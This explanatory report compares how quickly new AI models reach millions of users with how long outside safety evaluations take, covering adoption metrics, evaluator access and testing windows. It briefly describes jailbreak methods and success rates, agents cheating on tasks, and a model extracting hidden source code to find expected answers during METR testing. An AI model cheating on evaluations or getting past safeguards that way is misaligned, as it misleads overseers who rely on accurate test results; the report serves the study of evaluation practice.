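# How fast new AI models reach mass use and how long outside safety evaluation takes

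## AI models, the products built on them, and who evaluates them from outside

AI companies release new models every few months. A new model can reach millions of people within days, or hundreds of millions at once if its developer adds it to a product they already use. External evaluation, or safety testing by people who do not work for the developer, takes weeks or months and often depends on the developer's permission. Much of a model's use can therefore happen before anyone outside the company publishes a finding about its safety. The size of this gap and ways to narrow it concern regulators and app stores as much as testers.

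### Models and products

A model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer has adjusted by training on text, images and other data. Software applies the weights to a request and produces a reply. People use models through a product, which combines one or more models with an interface, instructions that the user never sees, tools such as web search, and often filters that check inputs and outputs. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a product. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction but calls a model inside an application a "system".

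The distinction between a model and a product matters to testers because a safety finding holds for a particular model in a particular setting. The same model may refuse a request in one product and answer it in another, whose owner wrote different instructions or left out a filter. A product can also keep its name and users while the developer replaces the underlying model. Outsiders can't see this change directly, but Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that a statistical method borrowed from exam design could detect it from the answers alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model or the software around it.

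People use a model through four main routes, and what an outside tester can examine depends on the route. In the developer's app, the tester sees what any user sees, but often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to the model on the developer's computers, usually for a fee per use. Evaluators like APIs because testing software can send thousands of prompts automatically.

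Many people use AI without ever choosing an AI product, because the model is built into a service they already had, such as a search engine or a bank's help desk. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through companies that deploy it but did not build it. Those companies add their own instructions and filters, so the developer's test results may not apply to the resulting products.

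The remaining route is open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way in June 2026. Evaluators with the weights need nobody's permission to test the model, and they can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. But users can also train the safety behaviour out of the model, and the developer cannot recall or correct copies that have already been downloaded.

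### What a safety evaluation tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and distinguishes this from measuring specific capabilities. Government testers use a wider definition that includes capabilities. The mandate of CAISSI, the US government's model-testing unit (called CAISI until 2026), centres on capabilities that may threaten national security. The wider definition seems better, since a model's refusal to help with a weapon matters only if the model could give useful help. A safety evaluation is therefore a structured test of both whether a model can cause or contribute to harm and whether it will do so.

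Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do when the evaluator tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw or guide someone with little training through a step in making a pathogen. They often measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Industry and government produce some of these tests together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a Scale AI test meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry.

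Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past them, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or spreading it over several innocent-looking messages. Evaluators measure the strength of safeguards by attacking them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's test results for dozens of models, reports that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance per attempt of getting past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

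Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again, so a low rate does not mean a model is nearly immune. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would break GPT-6.2 Astra about 25% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon about 69% of the time. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail every time, and developers can ban an account that keeps trying.

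Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of refusals alone but be useless. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques.

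Other tests check whether a model, when nobody is attacking it, deceives the person it works for or cheats on a task and reports success. Such behaviour matters more now that models work as agents, which use tools and carry out long jobs with little supervision. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, judging its answer to a question, whereas current models act across many steps. Gray Swan runs agents through 25 ordinary work scenarios and counts how often they cheat; Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs.

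Harmful advice to vulnerable users also belongs under behaviour, and it is hard to test. Anthropic's examples are a user who asks how to hurt themselves and a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. The second request is usually innocent, and the right reply may depend on who is asking. Brundage and colleagues put addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm in one risk category, separate from misuse and malfunction. This kind of harm can build up over weeks of conversation, so tests made of single questions tend to miss it.

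Performance benchmarking is a different activity that uses the same tools. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, so results can be compared between models. Benchmarks can measure either safety or skill, but the scores in a launch announcement mostly measure skill, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems. A long table of scores can look like evidence of thorough vetting even when it contains no safety results. Even public safety benchmarks cover less than their name suggests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight of them across 192 models and found that strictness of refusal, truthfulness and the handling of harm in context explained most of the differences between models. None of these is a dangerous capability, so a good score leaves it largely uncertain whether a model could help someone make weapons.

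Privacy compliance checks are even further removed from safety evaluation. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the next month DeepSeek's app left South Korean app stores at the urging of the country's privacy regulator. Both actions rested on privacy law, specifically on what data the company collected, where it sent the data and what it told users. Neither regulator had tested whether the model would help with a cyberattack, although news of such actions can give the impression that the model was found to be dangerous. Researchers do sometimes test a model for privacy by checking whether it repeats personal details from its training data, but this tests the model rather than the company's compliance with privacy law.

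### Developer testing, commissioned testing and independent testing

Developers test their own models before release and usually publish some of the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, describes fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. No outsider has comparable access. The weakness of this testing is that the developer decides what to test, what counts as a pass and which results to publish.

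In commissioned testing, the developer invites outsiders to help assess its model. OpenAI lists three forms: independent evaluations of areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes such work as a complement to internal assessments, for use "where appropriate", which in practice is for the developer to decide.

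An independent evaluator picks the model, designs the test and publishes the results without asking the developer's permission. The common label "third-party" covers both independent and commissioned work. Reuel and colleagues examined 248 sources published after models' release, covering matters such as bias, privacy and harmful content, and found that 211 came wholly from third parties. On bias and harmful content, these were broader and more rigorous than the developers' own reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that safety claims for AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

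Independent assessments mostly lack depth. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely show whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Evaluators get deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. Outside evaluators can therefore often have independence or access, but have trouble getting both. Developers have reason to be cautious, since access to a proprietary model's internals is a security risk. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of such models, adds that evaluators need privacy too, because it is hard to fully trust the independence of tests that the developer can watch.

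### Who the outside evaluators are, and what they can demand

Two government institutes do much of the official testing. The American one has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. By late October the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published evaluations, including those of Chinese open-weight models, carry the older name CAISI.

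The new name gave the unit no power to compel developers. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also small. An Associated Press report from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The report also said that the centre had no permanent leader, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and had stopped publishing its research. The last claim needs qualifying, because NIST's list of the centre's output includes an item on a Z.ai model that came out in mid-August and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027.

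In January 2024, the Biden administration began requiring AI developers to report safety test results to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Officials received the companies' own findings but not the models, and President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later. The federal testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary, and officials had not disclosed the document or its metrics when Wang (2026) reported on it in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

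The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. It too tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The institute says independent evaluations give a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, but the science is not yet mature enough for them to certify that a system is safe.

The best-known evaluators outside government are METR and Apollo Research. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit founded by Beth Barnes, studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research is known for testing models for deception. Both have examined models before release, which requires the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios, "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." His complaint is about incentives and does not show that any evaluator has slanted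 a finding, but outsiders are poorly placed to check. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HELM Safety* that other researchers could not corroborate the results of such pre-release tests.

HELM Safety, an academic project from Stanford University, tested 24 prominent models on the same five safety benchmarks and published the results for comparison. Companies such as Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis now do similar work on new releases. This form of external evaluation depends least on the developer, because anyone with an API account or open weights can do it. For a closed model, however, it can normally start only after the model's public release.

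Regulators can require cooperation that other outside evaluators have to ask for. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, require access to the model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. European data protection authorities can also order a company to hand over information and can restrict its processing of personal data, which in practice may shut an app out of a country. Their remit is limited to personal data, so a model that meets every privacy rule can still give instructions for making a nerve agent.

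## How fast new models reach mass use

Outsiders can normally test a closed model only once it is public, so it matters how many people start using it at the same time. That number is hard to find because companies publish user counts for products but rarely for the models inside them, and each company picks its own measure. A workable definition of mass use is that many millions of people get answers from the model in an ordinary week, whether or not they know its name.

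### What adoption figures count

Download totals count copies of an app or file, so they include people who opened it once and never came back, and they can only go up. Totals of registered accounts have the same problems, and one person may hold several accounts. Active users are the people who used a product at least once in a given day, week or month, so a product's monthly count is at least as high as its weekly count. None of these measures shows how much people use the product. The number of messages sent is a better measure of that, and economists who study work look at the share of working hours people spend using AI.

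How quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users depends on the measure. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and chief executive Sam Altman reported a million users five days later. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, about two months after launch. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, nearly a year after launch.

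Even the business press sometimes confuses downloads with users. PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* reported the figure as downloads, but it was the number of monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). An app with 650 million downloads could have far fewer regular users. OpenAI's figure of "more than one billion active users" covered all its products, not ChatGPT alone, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*.

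ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. Growth has been uneven. WERSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users* reports 500 million in March 2025, 700 million in August, and 800 million by OpenAI's developer conference that autumn. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026), citing The Information, puts the total at 900 million in February 2026 and still just short of a billion at the end of July, seven months behind OpenAI's plan.

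Then growth sped up. In early November Adam Fry, an OpenAI product head, said ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). But OpenAI had already announced the 1.2 billion total in late September, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), so most of the gain probably came in August and September. OpenAI had given free users unlimited text chats in early August, which may have helped.

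Google reports monthly users, and its Gemini app passed a billion in the autumn of 2026. Google also puts its models into Search, as AI Overviews (written summaries above the results) and AI Mode (a chatbot within Search). AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a figure of over 2.5 billion for AI Overviews.

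| Product | Latest total | Counted by | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | week | December 2026 | DoNews |
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | over 35 million | week | September 2026 | 三易生活 |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | month | October 2026 | Rijo |
| AI Mode in Google Search | over 1 billion | month | July 2026 | Pichai |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | over 2.5 billion | month | 2026 | PC Gamer |

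The weekly and monthly rows can't be ranked against each other because a monthly count includes people who used an assistant only once. The research firm Comscore provides a rough check. It estimated that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts to seven assistants and Gemini received 30%. Rijo points out that Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error.

### New apps that people have to choose

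A new app starts with no users, and each person has to hear of it and decide to try it. ChatGPT started this way and reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion monthly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A billion monthly users is an easier target than a billion weekly users, but Facebook also grew when far fewer people had smartphones.

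DeepSeek's app spread even faster at first. The company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and within a week its assistant was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the app had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's app in its first 18 days. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's lead, because ChatGPT had already been on the web for months when its app came out. Millions of people had installed DeepSeek's app before any privacy regulator acted against it.

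OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30, 2025. It was invitation-only and limited to iPhones in the United States and Canada. Bill Peebles, who led the project, reported a million downloads in under five days. Appfigures later estimated that new installs fell 45% from December 2025 to January 2026.

These apps reached millions or tens of millions of people in their first weeks. They are among the most successful launches in the industry's history, so a new app can spread this fast, but that speed may not be typical.

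### New models in products people already use

The installed base is the people who already use a product and receive a new model without doing anything, because the developer switches models on its own computers.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model for everyone in ChatGPT, including free users, and removed older models from the menu. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. After some users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, a popular older model, for paying customers within days.

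Yet this launch, too, looks slower when measured by how many people used GPT-5's most capable part. Almost everyone had access to GPT-5 within days, and it could pass harder questions to a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. But most people didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day. Three days after the launch, Altman posted that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

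Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and put it into AI Mode the same day, which it had not done with any earlier Gemini model. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it there. In December, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster version, became the default in AI Mode worldwide.

The 2026 launches followed a similar pattern, with a small group getting access first and the public getting a smaller model later. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family to trusted partners in a limited preview on June 26, at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Versions for its work and coding products followed in July. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, became the default for free users on August 6, 41 days after the preview began.

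However, free users received a new version of Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the August models in ChatGPT from the July ones, which stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work. The August version therefore became the free default the day it was released. Anyone who had tested the preview or the July version would have needed to check whether their findings still held for the closely related model that most people got.

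GPT-6 took about five weeks to go from a limited release to the general public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in early September, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". On October 8 OpenAI announced GPT-6 models for everyday chat. 凤凰网科技's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), a Chinese report, says most paid plans got GPT-6 Sol first, and free users and those on the cheap Go plan got GPT-6 Luna a day later.

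ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are an upper limit on how many people received GPT-6 that week, because OpenAI phased the model in and administrators could keep it off for business accounts. If half of those users received it, GPT-6 gained nearly 40 times as many users in about a week as DeepSeek's app gained downloads in 18 days.

Google kept Gemini 4 from most of the Gemini app's billion users. Rijo reports that Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, was available to consumers only on paid plans, and that Google at first restricted the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted cyber defenders. Days before Argon came out, Google had limited free accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not say how many paying AI subscribers it has, so the size of Argon's audience is unknown.

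A company's strongest model and its most widely used one are therefore usually different. The Decoder complained in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was a step up from the previous free default. Both points are fair, but the second matters more for safety because even the least capable model in a new family may be dangerous. In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's rules call for extra safeguards at that level.

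### Open weights, copied and hosted by others

A developer that releases open weights also gives up control of how the model spreads, because other companies can build it into their products or sell access to it. Microsoft, for example, was offering DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers nine days after the model's release. DeepSeek's user counts did not include people who used R1 through Microsoft.

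The usual measure of open models' use is downloads from sharing sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts most of them. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a single download by a hosting company can serve a million people. Pichai said Google's open Gemma models had over 900 million downloads by July 2026, including over 300 million of Gemma 4, which had come out in April.

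Downloads are more useful for comparing models. The US testing unit CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and attributed the broader spread of Chinese models to R1 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

Most releases do much less well. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. A month later, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. Size may explain part of the gap with gpt-oss, whose smaller version runs on a good laptop, while Kimi K2 Thinking needs a server. It doesn't explain much of the gap with R1, which is also very large. R1's enormous publicity at launch probably mattered more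 than a few points on a benchmark. Download counts leave out people who used Kimi through Moonshot's app or another company's service, so they understate its audience.

### What surveys and usage logs add

Surveys can show who uses AI and how much they rely on it, which company totals cannot. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2024, nearly 40% used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Among those with jobs, 23% had used it for work in the previous week, but only 9% used it every working day. When the economists repeated the survey a year later, overall use had reached about 55%, and workers were using AI in 5.7% of all working hours.

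Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. Someone who reads an AI summary in a search engine may sincerely answer that they don't use AI. Usage logs avoid this problem, but each company has logs only for its own product. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans without any person reading them. By July 2025 users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 per user. The share related to work fell from 47% to 27% in the year to June 2025 because other uses grew faster, but the number of work messages still more than tripled. The study left out business plans, so it understates how much people use ChatGPT for work.

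OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which uses aggregated records from individual plans, finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it. TechRepublic reports that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining. If that average includes only people who kept using ChatGPT, it overstates how much the typical new user's activity grows.

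Estimates of how many people use AI can differ by a factor of two depending on the method of counting. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* states that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. It also ranks the United States 24th in the world, with 28% of people using AI, about half the share that Bick and colleagues found. The lower figure matches an estimate by Microsoft, which infers use from activity on devices that run its software and then adjusts for the devices it can't see. Bick and colleagues used a survey that asked people directly. Neither method is obviously right, so whether "most" Americans are said to use AI depends on which one is chosen.

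### The argument that diffusion is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that figures like these make AI's spread look faster than it is. In their account, once people have access to a capability, they still have to learn what it is good for, and then organisations have to change how they work, which takes years. Regulation and caution slow things further in fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt their production lines around them.

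Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by Bick and colleagues, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely. The economists originally estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison with the personal computer, because computers were expensive and chatbots are free to try. In a later essay, they cite Altman's figure that almost a year after reasoning models came out, under 1% of free users were using them on a given day.

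The argument holds up fairly well for economic effects. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, American workers used no AI in about 94% of their working hours. ChatGPT Work and Codex, the OpenAI products people use for longer tasks, have about 3% as many weekly users as ChatGPT. Outside evaluators worried about agents making mistakes in hospitals or banks probably have more time than the launch figures suggest, because those institutions are slow to give agents important work.

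But slow learning and habit hold back adoption much less when the developer changes the default than when people have to choose the model themselves. The share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% within days of OpenAI letting ChatGPT pick the model for them.

Some harms can occur before a model is deeply adopted. A person in crisis can get harmful advice in their first conversation with a model, and someone who wants help with a weapon needs only access and a way past the safeguards. For these harms, the number of people who can reach a model matters more than the share of working hours it assists. Exposure before evaluation, the total use of a model between its release and the first outside evaluation, can therefore be large within days of release, even if economists would call adoption slow.

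Kimi K2 Thinking is better evidence against treating every release as an emergency. The model was capable and free to download, but relatively few people had downloaded it a month after its release. Evaluators with limited staff could reasonably test a model that is about to become the default in ChatGPT or Google Search first. They still could not ignore a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, because a skilled attacker needs only one copy, even if few downloads mean less risk to ordinary users.

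## What an outside evaluation involves and how long it takes

An evaluator whose tests are ready can get a first set of scores from a new model in a few days. It takes longer to obtain the right version of the model, find out how well it performs with help, and work out whether the scores are accurate.

### From contract to published report

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces some of the terms its outside testers sign. An unreleased model's outputs count as OpenAI's confidential information, and testers need the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, whatever the result. METR accepts no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it free use of their models. Software can't negotiate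 the contract, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a common standard could shorten the negotiation.

The developer then gives evaluators access, usually through a private API. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of mid-2026, along with a version without the usual guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Evaluators want the unguarded version because when a model refuses a request, they can't see what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says it also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers.

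Evaluators do as much as they can before they get access to a model. The AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report, but it can't finalize the prompts and tool settings until it has the model. METR already had a set of software tasks ready and had timed human contractors on most of them.

Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, takes skilled labour. Evaluators try different prompts, train the model further on examples, and build a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. When METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it tried two alternative scaffolds. Both seemed to do worse than its own scaffold, but METR could not complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment.

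Running the tests is the easiest step to automate. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt 170 tasks, using up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. It then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time each task takes a person. The model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. More tasks and repeated runs can narrow that interval, but they take time and computing power.

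Scores can be too low or too high, so people also have to read transcripts. METR reviewed many failed runs by hand and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Apparent successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. An automated monitor flags suspicious runs, and people rescore the clear cases of cheating as failures.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

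Before publishing, evaluators check their findings with the developer, which may know of a flaw in the test or a better way to use the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it knew of no evidence contradicting the core results and had shared any technique it knew to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams then reviewed the report. Such a review doesn't have to delay publication past launch. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, the day the model's limited preview began.

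The AI Security Institute divides its testing into tiers and gives the duration of a whole round at each. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A round with manual elicitation and some attacks by experts takes one to two weeks. The most thorough round can take several weeks and may include a human uplift study. The institute wrote this before February 2025 and called the tiers its "ideal end state", so these durations are closer to plans than to records of past testing.

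A worrying or surprising result in one round of evaluation triggers the next. The evaluation could be finished within two weeks if the model raises no concern, but a model that does raise concern needs more time just as its launch approaches. Language models can speed up the automated round by grading answers against a rubric written by experts, but they can't do much to speed up a study with human participants.

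### Access to the model, to information and enough time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of access that people often conflate. Access to the model ranges from "black-box", where evaluators send prompts and read outputs, to "white-box", where they can examine and alter its internal workings. Information covers training data, the product's settings, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. Time is how long evaluators have for the work. The paper combines these dimensions into three access levels (AL).

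| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training | Also training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and filter responses | Also full access to internal activity and filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training data, description of safeguards | Also details of the developer's test methods and settings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data |
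| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Evaluators who lack access, information or time can partly make up for it with more of another. For example, if they can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they need fewer runs for a reliable estimate. But documents cannot replace examining the model's internals when the problem is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Extra information is also of little use if evaluators have no time to read it.

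The scheme is weakest in how it treats time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet set the same minimum time for AL1 as for AL2. Real evaluations also mix levels. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes unusually detailed information about safeguards, while Anthropic gave evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most a week. Reports would be clearer if they described each dimension separately.

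The paper argues that developers could offer AL2 now without significant security risk. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model.

### What evaluators can establish in one to three weeks

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing benchmarks, try known jailbreaks and roughly judge whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong.

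Short tests are much better at showing that a problem exists than at showing that it doesn't. A team that finds a working jailbreak on the first afternoon has proved that one exists, but a team that finds none in three weeks has shown only that the methods it tried failed. A capability score is also usually a minimum, because someone with more time or a better scaffold may get more from the model. Evaluators can also report a danger that isn't there, though this is less likely when they have time to rerun a test.

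Comparing a new model with an earlier one is easier because the tests and reference scores already exist. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and considered two dangers: AI greatly speeding up AI research, and AI operating independently of human control. It did not assess misuse, chemical or biological capabilities, or the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended), so its judgment does not cover those risks.

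A short window is least adequate for a model that can do something new, since nobody may have written the right test yet.

### The 20-day benchmark and the windows evaluators get

The best-known standard for testing time comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, evaluation teams should have time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate for the risk and the method. The chapter gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

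Charnock and colleagues at times describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the code gives the figure only as an example. A developer that allowed ten days for a complicated test would struggle to defend that, but would not automatically have broken the code. The example applies to the developer's own teams, and a separate clause extends the same provision to outside evaluators. The code does not require evaluators to spend all 20 days on the exact version that goes on sale.

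Developers can also do without outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already passed the full process. The same applies if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. In that case, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Evidence on how long testers actually get is patchy. Much of the discussion draws on the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 11, 2025). The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's figures covered both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups, so they don't measure external evaluation alone. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*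 repeats the newspaper's comparison with GPT-4 and quotes a tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

| Model or period | Testers | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI's safety testers | Six months | City AM |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes less than a week | City AM |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
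| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | One week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| Frontier models, mid-2026 | Unnamed outside testers | In some cases days instead of weeks | Axios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR |

The one-week windows for the Claude models were about a quarter as long as the code's example. The Axios figure comes from "some testers", so it may not be typical. Still, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

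How long outside evaluators had in late 2026 is harder to establish. On September 22, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic, but METR's list of evaluations gives publication dates, not the time allowed. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators that autumn, but having more evaluators does not necessarily mean each gets more time.

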